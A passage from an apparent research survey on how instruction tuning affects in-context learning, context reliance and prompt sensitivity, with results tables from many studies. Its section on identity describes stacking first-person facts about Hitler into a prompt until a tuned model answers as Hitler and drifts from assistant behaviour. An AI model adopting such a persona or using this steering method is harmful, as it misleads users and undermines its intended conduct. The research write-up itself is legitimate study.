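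Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the reversal of sentiment as part of the rule and applied it to ordinary reviews. If a model mostly registers the word "wonderful" next to the label "negative", the example works almost like one with a reversed label. On this reading, the smaller models failed because they used the examples but inferred the wrong rule from them.

An automatic check would not easily catch such examples. The edits were so small that a search based on word overlap still returned 93 per cent of the same top eight examples afterwards. There is also no safe position for the edited examples in the prompt. With 24 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B did worse when the edited ones were in the middle or nearest the query than when they came first. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse when they came first (83.4 per cent) than when they were nearest the query (97.1 per cent).

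The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected on film reviews. Qiu and colleagues also tested logic puzzles, using eight worked examples. They added distracting facts to these examples and reordered the premises, which left the reasoning and the answer correct. The accuracies below are for the hardest puzzles.

| Model | No examples | Eight original examples | Eight edited examples |
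|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

Editing the examples lowered accuracy for every model, but five of the eight still did better with the edited examples than with none. The original examples raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy by about 16 points on these puzzles, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that the same model gained almost nothing from examples on GSM8K and MATH. Whether a strong model needs examples therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Gemma-4-31B solved 87 per cent of the puzzles without examples and did slightly worse with either kind.

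### Where tuned models use examples well

Tuned models can also make better use of examples than their base models. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, used language models to detect posts and web text that promote illegal goods and services. For each item, they retrieved the 32 labelled examples closest in meaning. The tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all had higher F1 scores than the base versions.

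This is compatible with the Spectrum Suite results. Each item had one right label, "benign" or "illicit", and the labels had their ordinary meanings. The examples therefore mostly matched the prior, which makes the task closer to elicitation than to steering. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to tuned models sticking more closely to the permitted labels, which would help on almost any classification task.

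The model still depended on information in the examples. When Wu and colleagues kept the example texts but removed their labels, the tuned Mistral model did worse than with no examples, and the share of harmless items it flagged rose from 8 to 42 per cent. In another test, they put an exact copy of the query, with its correct label, among dozens of unrelated examples. Mistral found and used the copy almost every time.

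Examples were more valuable still when the model had to sort items into 12 illegal categories and a benign one. On the two-way task, most models stopped improving after about 32 randomly chosen examples, but on the 13-way task they were still improving at 128. A model knows roughly what "fraud" and "counterfeit" mean, but it cannot know where these particular researchers drew the line between them. (With 32 or more examples, Mistral also learned reversed labels on the two-way task.)

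### A new identity from a handful of facts

Examples in the prompt can even override what a model was trained to say about its identity. When asked who it is, a chat model says that it is an AI assistant, because post-training taught it to. In 2026, researchers tested how easily examples could change this answer. They filled the prompt of the tuned Llama 3.3 70B model with questions and first-person answers about harmless details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and his taste in music. No single answer was enough to identify him.

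With about six of these facts in the prompt, the model answered as Hitler half the time when asked about its identity, and with 15 it nearly always did. GPT-4.1 followed a similar curve but levelled off at around 90 per cent. Answers also changed on subjects the facts had not mentioned. A second model rated how well Llama's answers to 38 questions about ethics, daily life and other topics fitted a harmless assistant, and the average rating fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100.

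The shape of the curve fits *Belief Dynamics*, in which examples add up as evidence: the first few have little effect, then a few more change the model's behaviour. But the evidence has to point to something the model already knows as a whole. The same method produced essentially no new persona from up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or the names of birds, while facts about a United States president produced answers related to that president 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

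The researchers think most of this is role-play. In an attempt to repeat the experiment with the facts in a single message, Llama sometimes wrote that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone. If the model treats the examples as an implicit request to play a part, instruction tuning may have made it more responsive to them, because tuning trains models to infer what a user wants. The researchers tested only tuned models, so they could not check this.

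In a further experiment, examples in the prompt had less effect when the default was stronger. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same facts about Hitler, then used examples to bring back the ordinary assistant. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, the model answered with the new identity 71 per cent of the time, and the examples reversed 68 per cent of the drop in the rating of its answers. After five passes, it answered with the new identity 99 per cent of the time, and the examples reversed only 14 per cent of the drop. These results are early, but the experiment comes close to a direct test of the idea that more fine-tuning makes a default harder for a prompt to change.

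### What separates the cases

The sharp priors of tuned models do little harm on a science test, where each question has one right answer, but they do much more harm when the model has to represent the range of answers a person might give.

Whether examples improve the top answer depends more on what the model would have answered without them. Examples can help when that answer would have been wrong or uncertain, as with the edited pictures and the 13 categories of illegal promotion. If the model would have been right anyway, as with grade-school mathematics, even perfect examples can't improve the answer, though misleading ones can still make it worse.

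Examples can still overcome an unfavourable prior if they are clear enough. The facts about Hitler were very improbable coming from an AI assistant, but together they fitted almost nobody else. The examples are less clear in a Spectrum Suite task where the model sees up to nine choices by a simulated traveller, each among three flights, and predicts the next. Each choice carries at most 1.6 bits of information, and the traveller might care about any combination of price, duration, stops and departure time. The base models were right 41 to 44 per cent of the time and the tuned models about 41 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Tuning reduced accuracy somewhat, but most of the difficulty was already present in the base models, because a few choices of flight reveal so little about what a traveller wants.

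## Why do tuned models answer from memory when the prompt says otherwise?

Suppose a prompt contains a passage saying that an earthquake in 2030 destroyed most of Kabul and led the Afghan government to move its capital to Herat, then asks for the capital of Afghanistan. A model that uses the passage will answer "Herat", but an instruction-tuned model may answer "Kabul", as it would without the passage. This is probably because many fine-tuning examples contain passages that agree with facts already stored in the model's weights. The model can answer those examples from memory, so fine-tuning does little to train it to rely on the passage instead.

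The Herat passage comes from *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024), which tracks context reliance during instruction tuning. Context reliance is the degree to which a model answers from text in the prompt when that text conflicts with what it learned in training.

### Context reliance rises, then falls

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama-2, Mistral and Pythia) on three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). They tested the models every 50 updates, for up to two passes through the data. To measure ordinary ability, they averaged scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

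They measured context reliance with several sets of conflicts between prompt and memory. One has 400 questions about invented world events, including the move to Herat. Another has biographies of 500 real people with the names swapped, so that Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa. In a third, the model has to give a famous saying the wrong ending, such as "heavy" for "Absence makes the heart grow". An answer counted as following the prompt if it contained the word or name the prompt called for.

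When the researchers tuned Llama-2 on TULU, its context reliance rose from 30 to 60 per cent, then fell to around 35 per cent. On the invented world events alone, it rose from 40 to almost 90 per cent before falling. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, while the average score on ordinary benchmarks kept rising long after. The same rise and fall appeared with all three datasets and all three model families.

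Llama-2 came to rely more on the prompt early in tuning, then lost most of that gain, ending slightly above its base model. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best benchmark scores would probably pick one from after the peak. Even the reading comprehension benchmark, SQuAD, would not reveal the decline, because its passages agree with the facts and a model can do well by using either the passage or its memory.

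"Kabul" is arguably a reasonable answer to the question about Afghanistan, since the passage is set in 2030 and Kabul is the capital today. The researchers therefore also tried an explicit instruction to answer only from the supplied context, which makes "Kabul" much harder to defend. Context reliance still fell in much the same way.

### Which training examples cause the fall

Fine-tuning made Llama-2 more likely to answer from memory in general, including about facts that the fine-tuning data never mentioned. Goyal and colleagues used questions about national capitals to test whether the model was instead learning new facts that contradicted the test passages. They removed the Alpaca examples that name a country or its capital, about 5 per cent of the total, and Llama-2 still showed the rise and fall.

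A shortage of training examples with passages does not seem to explain the drop in context reliance. Only about 30 per cent of Alpaca's examples include a passage, but context reliance also fell when the researchers trained on those examples alone. It even fell during training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

Removing examples that the model could answer without the passage prevented the fall in context reliance. The researchers hid the passage, measured how predictable each answer still was to the model, and discarded the 25 per cent of examples with the most predictable answers. Context reliance then barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall on SQuAD. The smaller amount of data probably doesn't explain this, because context reliance had still fallen when 70 per cent of Alpaca was removed. However, the filtering lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks.

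Some of these predictable answers concern well-known facts, such as which country Lionel Messi plays for. Others become predictable partway through the response, because during training the model is given the correct words up to each point. If the prompt names a country and asks for its five top goalscorers, the model needs the prompt to produce the first name, but it can infer the country from that name when it produces the other four.

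In all of these examples, memory and prompt lead to the same answer, so training on them cannot teach the model which to use when they disagree. Flan-PaLM's training had a similar gap because its labels always had their ordinary meanings. Proposals to add passages with false facts to the training data are based on the same reasoning.

### How familiar facts pull attention back

If examples with familiar facts cause the fall, context reliance might be expected to fall from the start. Goyal and colleagues explain the delay with a transformer that has one layer and one attention head. Its input consists of a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". Let a be the share of attention on the context, and ignore the small amount on the relation. The model's score for the right answer is then

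a × (support from the context) + (1 − a) × (support from the subject).

Support from the subject is the model's memory, since "Thailand" alone already makes "Bangkok" more likely. If the scores of the other answers don't depend on a, each training example pushes a up or down in proportion to

(support from the context − support from the subject) × (1 − p),

where p is the probability the model already gives to the right answer. An unfamiliar fact pushes attention towards the context, because the subject offers no help. A familiar fact pushes it towards the subject if memory supports the answer more strongly than the context does. Either way, the push is weak when the model already gets the example right.

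The balance can change, as in the invented numbers below, where the difference in support is 12 for the unfamiliar fact and −4 for the familiar one.

| | With 50% of attention on the context | With 95% of attention on the context |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar fact: probability of the right answer | 20% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar fact: push towards the context | +9.6 | +0.2 |
| Familiar fact: probability of the right answer | 95% | 77% |
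| Familiar fact: push towards the context | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Total push | +9.4 | −0.7 |

Early in tuning, the model gets the unfamiliar facts wrong, so they have the most influence on training. Once it has learned to read them from the context, they have little effect. By then, relying less on memory has made the model slightly less certain of the familiar facts, and training on those shifts its attention back towards the subject. If a test passage then contradicts a familiar fact, the model is more likely to give the answer it remembers.

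The formal proof covers just two gradient steps that change only the attention weights, and it shows that the direction reverses for some learning rate. In the example above, attention could instead settle at the level where the two pushes cancel and stay there. It falls only if training overshoots that level or the level itself moves.

Another result in the paper suggests that the level does change. When training also changes the weights that store facts, the model starts to memorise the answers to the unfamiliar examples, so it needs the context less and less. Adding examples that test recall without a passage further strengthens the pull towards the subject.

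In the real Llama-2, average attention on the passage also rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from this, because information from the passage spreads to other positions in a deep network, so attention on the passage no longer measures how much the model uses it.

By the same reasoning, training could produce the opposite fault if using the prompt were the easier way to reduce the loss. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports such a case from pretraining on synthetic tasks. The study varied the number of demonstrations in each training context, then compared performance when demonstrations supported the learned rule with performance when they conflicted with it.

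For operations on bits and strings, the gap between the two grew steadily with longer training contexts, and performance with conflicting demonstrations approached chance. The models had come to rely on the demonstrations instead of storing the rule. But on a task in arithmetic modulo 10, longer contexts made no difference. Whether a model comes to rely too much on the prompt therefore depends on the task, and apparently on whether using the demonstrations is simpler than learning the rule.

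A model can get better at relying on a passage while getting worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, on data whose answers depend on supplied text. The model became more faithful to such text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9 per cent. Its answers also became shorter, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because scores fell considerably even among answers of similar length.

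### Finding a planted sentence

A model can also fail to use the prompt when nothing in it contradicts a known fact. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park into a long, irrelevant text, then asked a question that the sentence answers. They ran 400 tests per model, combining 20 text lengths with 20 positions for the sentence, and measured recall as the share of expected keywords that appeared in the output. They supplied the opening words of the answer to make the comparison with base models fairer.

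They tested eight open models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each, they compared the base model with the developer's instruction-tuned version, and ran the tuned version with and without its chat template.

With the template, six of the eight tuned models had lower recall than their base models. One was about level, and one improved from 86.9 to 95.6 per cent. Removing the template raised recall in all eight tuned models, by 0.2 to 14.6 percentage points, with a median of about 3.

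The template consistently lowers recall, but mostly by a small amount. Llama-2-7B-Chat's recall was 99.8 per cent without the template and 99.2 per cent with it. Llama-2-13B-Chat's fell from 95.8 to 92.1 per cent, so it missed nearly twice as many keywords with the template, which could matter to somebody searching a contract for one clause. In the worst case, a tuned model's recall was 99.3 per cent without the template and 84.7 per cent with it. It fell to 72.0 per cent when the researchers also stopped supplying the opening words.

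Recall recovers without the template, so tuning cannot have erased the model's ability to find the planted sentence. The special tokens seem to trigger a habit that the model learned in conversations. It is less clear whether this habit also causes the failures in the conflict tests. Goyal and colleagues applied the relevant instruction template throughout, so their results don't show whether context reliance would recover without it. Also, a model that misses the planted sentence has not necessarily answered from memory.

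### Attention to the user's text

Wang and colleagues suspected that tuned models learn to give less weight to text that the template marks as the user's. They measured attention as the model produced the first word of its answer. In one middle layer, they chose the attention head that gave the most weight to the user's text, then compared its attention with and without the template. They excluded the template's own tokens and rescaled the remaining attention weights to sum to one.

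With the template, attention to the user's text fell in every model, and attention to the assistant's text rose. But some of these models, including Llama-3 and Gemma-2, still found the planted sentence every time at the lengths used for this measurement. So less attention to the user's text is not enough on its own to make a model fail.

The researchers then directly increased the attention on the user's text. In one head per layer, they multiplied the weights on everything else by a number between 0 and 1, then rescaled all the weights to sum to one. If the user's text has 60 per cent of the attention and the multiplier is 0.5, the remaining 40 per cent shrinks to 20, and after rescaling the user's text has 60/80, or 75 per cent.

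For Llama-2-13B-Chat, this raised recall from 0.921 to 0.938, a little under half the gain from removing the template. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it closed about a third of a very small gap. The researchers picked the best of six multipliers for each model on the same kind of test, which may make these results look better than they should. They tried only the two Llama-2 models because altering individual heads rules out some efficient ways of computing attention.

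However, more attention to the user's text made both models very slightly worse on DROP, a reading test that requires counting, sorting or adding up facts from a passage. Wang and colleagues describe the link between attention and recall as a correlation and acknowledge that attention may not fully explain the bias. The intervention is somewhat stronger evidence than a correlation because changing attention did change recall, but the changes were small.

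Their training runs suggest that the instruction data matters more than the presence of a template. They fine-tuned the same base models on three datasets with the same template, this time without supplying the opening words of the answer. They also estimated how many instructions in each dataset call for close use of the user's text, based on where a small tuned model's attention went as it produced the response.

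| Fine-tuning data | Instructions that depend on the user's text | Recall, Llama-2-7B | Recall, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 10% | 34% | 90% |
| UltraChat | 18% | 98.5% | 100% |
| WizardLM | 23% | 74% | 98% |

For Llama-2, the best and worst datasets differed by 65 points, far more than the gap between template and no template in any released model. ShareGPT has the fewest instructions that depend on the user's text and gave the lowest recall, as the explanation predicts. But WizardLM has the most and still did worse than UltraChat, even though WizardLM's tests used shorter texts. Other properties of a dataset evidently matter too.

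### Conflicts in more recent models

The problem persisted in small open models in 2025, though its size varied with the model and the kind of conflict. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tested models for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and places them in the prompt. Qwen3-8B answered 71 per cent of questions correctly with ordinary passages and 56 per cent when the passages contradicted what it had learned in training. Adding irrelevant text that contradicted nothing lowered its accuracy to 59 per cent, so answering from memory is not the only reason a model can do badly with documents.

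The researchers created those contradictions by replacing names in the passages. Goyal and colleagues had criticised older tests of this kind because the software that replaces a name often misses some mentions of it, so the passage contradicts itself. A model that gives the old answer may then be answering from part of the text rather than from memory.

The same paper reports results on two existing sets of conflicts, ConFiQA (the first three rows below) and FaithEval (the last row). The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one when the model had the full passage and no special prompting.

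| Kind of conflict | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question that takes one step | 49.0% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Several steps, one changed fact | 41.3% | 55.1% | 21.5% |
| Several steps, several changed facts | 22.5% | 50.2% | 12.5% |
| Conflict in the reasoning, not in a single fact | 53.1% | 23.8% | 37.7% |

Questions with several steps are harder even when no facts are changed, so the most useful comparison is between one changed fact and several. Changing several facts instead of one lowered the score by 19 points for Llama, 9 for Mistral and 5 for Qwen. Perhaps each changed fact is another point where the model can rely on memory instead of the prompt.

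Qwen did best with changed facts but worst when the conflict was in the reasoning. Part of its disadvantage on reasoning conflicts may come from how it worded its answers, because the disadvantage was smaller on a measure that gives credit for partly matching answers. Still, a model's score on one kind of conflict is a poor predictor of its score on another.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. One specially designed prompt raised Llama's score from 22.5 to 57.3 per cent when several facts were changed, so the model could use many of the passages it had failed to use before. But the same prompt lowered its FaithEval score from 53.1 to 15.1 per cent.

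These models may also detect a conflict without acting on it. In pairs of statements where one agreed with the model's memory and the other contradicted it, the two kinds produced clearly separate patterns of internal activity. In the Qwen models, the separation was generally greater in the later layers. However, the patterns might only reflect how familiar a statement is, which a model could detect without comparing the passage with its memory.

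These results do not show how much instruction tuning contributed, because they do not compare any tuned model with its own base version. They also cannot replace tests of much larger assistants. Exact matching adds uncertainty, because an answer that does not match the passage may come from memory, a reasoning mistake or unexpected phrasing.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a related problem in measuring how far instructions can change a model's reliance on supplied facts. The prompts at the two ends of its comparison also led models to format their answers differently, and the scoring method was more sensitive to one format than the other, so the difference in scores could not measure the change in reliance.

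The same paper found that supplied facts helped a great deal, even though they came from Wikidata, a public database that the models had almost certainly seen in training. An earlier clinical study had found that such facts help only when they are missing from the training data. But the clinical study let the model use its memory in the comparison condition, which the 2026 experiment prohibited. The estimated benefit of supplying a fact therefore depends on whether the model can use its memory in the comparison condition.

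## How much do wording, format and a changing user population matter?

Rewording an instruction typically lowers an instruction-tuned model's accuracy by a few points, and changing the format has occasionally lowered it by tens of points. Larger and newer models usually vary less. A change of users has a large effect on small models tuned on one group's prompts. These models nearly always performed worse than models tuned on the new group's prompts.

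These cases involve ordinary tasks with different wording, formatting or groups of users. But a low score on unfamiliar prompts may only mean that those prompts are harder.

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, show one way to tell whether scores drop because the examples and test questions come from different datasets or because the questions are harder. They gave LLaMA models and their instruction-tuned versions, called Alpaca, examples from ordinary datasets. The models scored lower on test datasets without the accidental clues that often give answers away. When the researchers kept these harder questions fixed and changed only the source of the examples, scores changed little. So part of the original gap came from the difficulty of the questions.

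### Unfamiliar wording

For *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2024) asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write the instructions they would use for benchmark tasks. The students wrote 319 instructions for over 80 tasks. The researchers chose models with public instruction-tuning data so they could compare the students' wording with the wording used in training. The prompts contained no demonstrations.

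| Model | Phrasings from training | New phrasings | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |

These drops average 3.8 points, although the paper's text gives the average as over five. The drop for T0++ was not statistically significant. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, but the two Alpaca models lost about 15 points on tasks with several categories. Scores varied more among the new phrasings than among the familiar ones, so a user's result depended partly on which phrasing they happened to choose.

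The questions were the same under both kinds of instruction, so harder questions were not the cause. The students might have written worse instructions than the ones in the training data, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a further test on seven datasets, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better on average with a training instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but new one. For example, when the task was to identify the language of a text, the wrong instruction asked for the category that a set of words belongs to, which called for the same form of answer. The model may have taken the form of the answer from the familiar wording and worked out the task from the question itself.

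The gap was no smaller for the largest Flan-T5 than for the smallest, which has 80 million parameters. More recent models show a clearer benefit from size. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on ranking passages for search queries, with ten paraphrases of the same instruction. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of a model's first ten results.

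| Qwen3 model | Worst paraphrase | Best paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 8 billion | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The queries and candidate passages never changed, so their difficulty cannot explain the range. However, Choi did not compare the paraphrases with Qwen3's original instruction-tuning data, so the experiment measures sensitivity to wording in general. The worst paraphrase may not be the one least like that data.

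Some newer models hardly react to rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on original and reworded versions of 262 dilemmas about whether to deal first with a living being or an object. The rewording produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living being first. The paper rightly warns against extending this result to arbitrary rewording. A language model wrote the new versions, and the researchers discarded any that either of two other models rejected, so these rewrites may depart less from the originals than rewrites by 36 graduate students would.

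Studies conflict on whether instruction tuning makes a model more or less sensitive to wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that almost all the chat models it tested were less sensitive than their base models on ARC, a set of school science questions. Adding a single demonstration also lowered sensitivity substantially. But *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that conventional instruction tuning often made models more sensitive than their base models, and did so for Llama-3-8B on every training dataset. The 2025 study tuned its own models and tested them on varied everyday instructions instead of science questions. The difference may come from the broader post-training of released chat models or from the choice of test.

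Even if tuning helps on average, a tuned model can still do very badly with some prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the gap between Llama-2-70B-chat's scores with the best and worst prompts reached 45 points, and its score with the worst prompt was as low as 9 per cent.

A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret when researchers reword the benchmark questions and leave the instruction alone. The model may have seen the original questions in pretraining, perhaps with their answers, a possibility that *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) raises for its own results on ARC. If so, the original wording was unfairly easy, and the drop reveals memorisation. The study also found that some paraphrases had added or omitted information, which can make a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original.

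### Equivalent formats

Punctuation and spacing can matter as much as words. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts for the same prompt. One layout might put "Passage:" and "Answer:" on separate lines, and another might use capitals, change the separators or number the options with Roman numerals. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten layouts and recorded the spread, the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst.

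The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, and the median across models and numbers of demonstrations was 7.5 points. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. GPT-3.5, which is instruction-tuned, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Sclar and colleagues kept the demonstrations, their order and the test items fixed, so harder tasks cannot explain the spread in accuracy. They also took the most probable of the permitted options as the model's answer, so stray text in the output could not lower the score. The figures have limits as evidence about prompt shift. The spread compares the best layout with the worst, so somebody who picks a layout at random loses less accuracy on average. And LLaMA-2-13B, which showed the 76-point swing, is a base model, so its sensitivity to format cannot come from a mismatch with instruction-tuning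 data.

A layout that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. This would be expected if each model's training determined which layouts work, but the experiment did not test that. The differences also make comparisons between models unreliable. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model led by at least two points with one layout, the other led by at least two points with a different layout 14 per cent of the time.

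Format still mattered in 2025, as Lim and Lim's experiment with answer labels showed. A smaller check in *CaLLM* (2026) found, less expectedly, that the template a developer designed for a model is not always the best one for a particular task. On one collection of tasks, Gemma 3 scored 0.31 with the template of Alpaca, an older instruction dataset, and 0.21 with its own chat template. The gap was largest on tasks with structured output, such as completing code. On another collection, the two templates were level overall, and each did better on some kinds of task.

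### Fine-tuning on one template

Many organisations fine-tune a released model further for a single job, often with the same template in every training example. The template then predicts the desired behaviour as well as the task description does, so training does not push the model to rely on one more than the other. If the template changes later, part of what triggered the new behaviour is missing, and the model may answer more as it did before fine-tuning. The chat template's effect on finding a planted sentence, described earlier, may have a similar cause.

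In *CrisisSense-LLM*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on more than 60,000 labelled posts about disasters. The model had to identify the type of event, whether the post was useful for humanitarian aid, and the kind of aid involved, all in a fixed data format. Before fine-tuning, the chat version got all three right for 4 per cent of the test posts, compared with 61 per cent for the best fine-tuned version.

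When the template differed from the one used in training, accuracy fell, by more than 50 per cent in the worst case, and answers departed from the required format. A new template does not make the posts harder to classify, and some of the lost accuracy may reflect correct answers that the scoring software could not read. The software searched for particular field names and recorded a label as missing if it could not find them.

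*Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024) also describes models trained with a single template, here on Japanese tasks, and then tested with several. On two of the tasks, answer format again mattered, with accuracy varying greatly depending on whether the template required letters or numbers.

Rewording the instruction while keeping the form of the answer seems safer. Choi fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on one fixed instruction, then tested them on the ten paraphrases, none of which appeared in training. Sensitivity to wording, measured as the standard deviation of the score across paraphrases, fell by 54 to 71 per cent in the two smaller models, even though they had been trained on only one wording.

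For the 8-billion-parameter model, the effect of fine-tuning depended on the training instruction. Fine-tuning with a short instruction, which asked only whether the passage answered the query, raised the score under all ten paraphrases. Fine-tuning with a longer one, which had strict rules for rejecting loosely related passages, raised it under eight and lowered it slightly under two. Sensitivity was 0.0126 before fine-tuning, 0.0086 after training with the short instruction and 0.0189 after training with the long one. Neither change was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between the two instructions was. Gemma 2 showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral showed none.

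Effects this small can depend on how researchers score the answers. On a product-search task, Choi found that fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B more sensitive to wording when the model wrote out its answer. The increase disappeared when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Nearly every written answer used a permitted label, so formatting errors do not explain the difference. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) had already attributed some apparent prompt sensitivity to the evaluation method.

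The wording of a training prompt can also affect how well a model does on other tasks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, fine-tuned Llama-2 and Qwen3 models on one task and then on another. For the second task they made 21 copies of the model, one trained with the original instruction and 20 with paraphrases of it. They tested every copy on both tasks and on a third that was new to it.

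Within each experiment, the copies did about equally well on the second task, but their scores on the first task and the unseen task differed widely. In one experiment with Llama-2-7B-chat, the second task was to summarise Amazon reviews. Training with "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review" gave scores 65 per cent lower on the first task and 55 per cent lower on the unseen task than training with the original instruction did. Training with "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review" gave scores 91 per cent higher on the first task and 52 per cent higher on the unseen task.

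The comparison keeps difficulty constant because every copy answered the same test prompts for the first and third tasks. The changes are relative, so a low starting score can make them look large. Chance differences between training runs may also have caused them. Such differences could also explain why paraphrases that preserved performance on the first task tended to help on unseen tasks, since an unlucky run might lower scores on all tasks.

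Before any training on the second task, Shi and colleagues measured the probability the model gave the correct answers under each paraphrase. Paraphrases that made the correct answers more probable tended to do less damage to other tasks, a result that is harder to attribute to chance. A likely reason is that training had less to change when the prompt already led the model close to the right answer. The experiment does not show whether a copy trained on one paraphrase would do worse on the same task with another, because each copy was tested with the prompt it was trained on.

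### When the users change

Users also differ in what they ask about and how they ask it. Seegmiller and Preum studied these differences in WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used the opening prompt and response from each of about 479,000 English conversations.

They divided this data by time, user group and region. For time, they sorted the prompts by date into twelve equal parts, which they call months. For user groups, they treated each internet address as one user and grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, which gave eight groups with enough data. For region, they used nine places, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

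The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each comparison used two copies of the same base model. They trained the "shifted" copy on data from an earlier period, another user group or another region, and the "matched" copy on an equal amount of data from the same source as the test prompts. Both copies answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers ran 192 such comparisons for each base model.

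Seegmiller and Preum measured the shift by comparing 1,000 of the shifted copy's training prompts with 1,000 prompts from the test source. MAUVE, one of their measures, groups prompts into clusters by the model's internal representations and compares how the two sets are spread over the clusters. It is near 1 when the sets overlap closely and near 0 when they hardly do. The Δ-score is the probability that a random test prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU measures shared sequences of up to four words, and a lower value means more shift.

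| | Random split | User group | Time | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Δ-score | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Shifted copy lost | – | 87% | 44% | 88% |
| Shifted copy won | – | 2% | 37% | 1% |
| Tie | – | 9% | 16% | 9% |

A fourth measure, perplexity, tracks how poorly the tuned model predicts the text of the new prompts. It stayed close to its level for random splits, possibly because pretraining had already covered so much text.

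When training and test prompts came from different periods, the shifted copy did only slightly worse than the matched copy, but its disadvantage tended to grow with the time between training and use. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on months 0 to 3 lost 53 per cent of comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won 30 per cent. When the prompts came from different user groups or regions, the shifted copy almost never won. The larger Qwen model did no better against its matched copy than the smaller one did.

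Averaged over all settings, the shifted copy lost 73 per cent of comparisons. This does not mean that quality fell by 73 per cent, because a judge can consistently prefer one answer by only a small margin.

Harder prompts cannot explain the losses, because both copies answered the same prompts. For user groups and regions, better training data from one source cannot explain them either. Every group and every region served as both training source and test source, so a copy trained on generally better data would have won some comparisons even when it was the shifted copy. The test over time does not rule out this explanation, because the matched copy always had the more recent data. If the OpenAI models' answers improved during the year, a copy trained on later answers would do better on prompts from any month.

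The shifted copy lost twice as often in the user-group test as in the time test, even though prompts shifted less between user groups than over time by all three measures in the table. The amount of measured shift therefore does not explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that the two copies in the time test learned from much of the same material. For example, one copy drew on months 0 to 3 and the other on months 0 to 7. Copies for different user groups or regions had no such overlap.

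Repeated prompts may also have helped the matched copies. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts out of the training data, but they noticed that heavy users often sent variations of one template. A matched copy could therefore have trained on prompts nearly identical to a test prompt, perhaps from the same person. Putting all of each user's prompts in either the training or the test data would separate the benefit of training on the same person's prompts from the benefit of training on prompts from others in the group.

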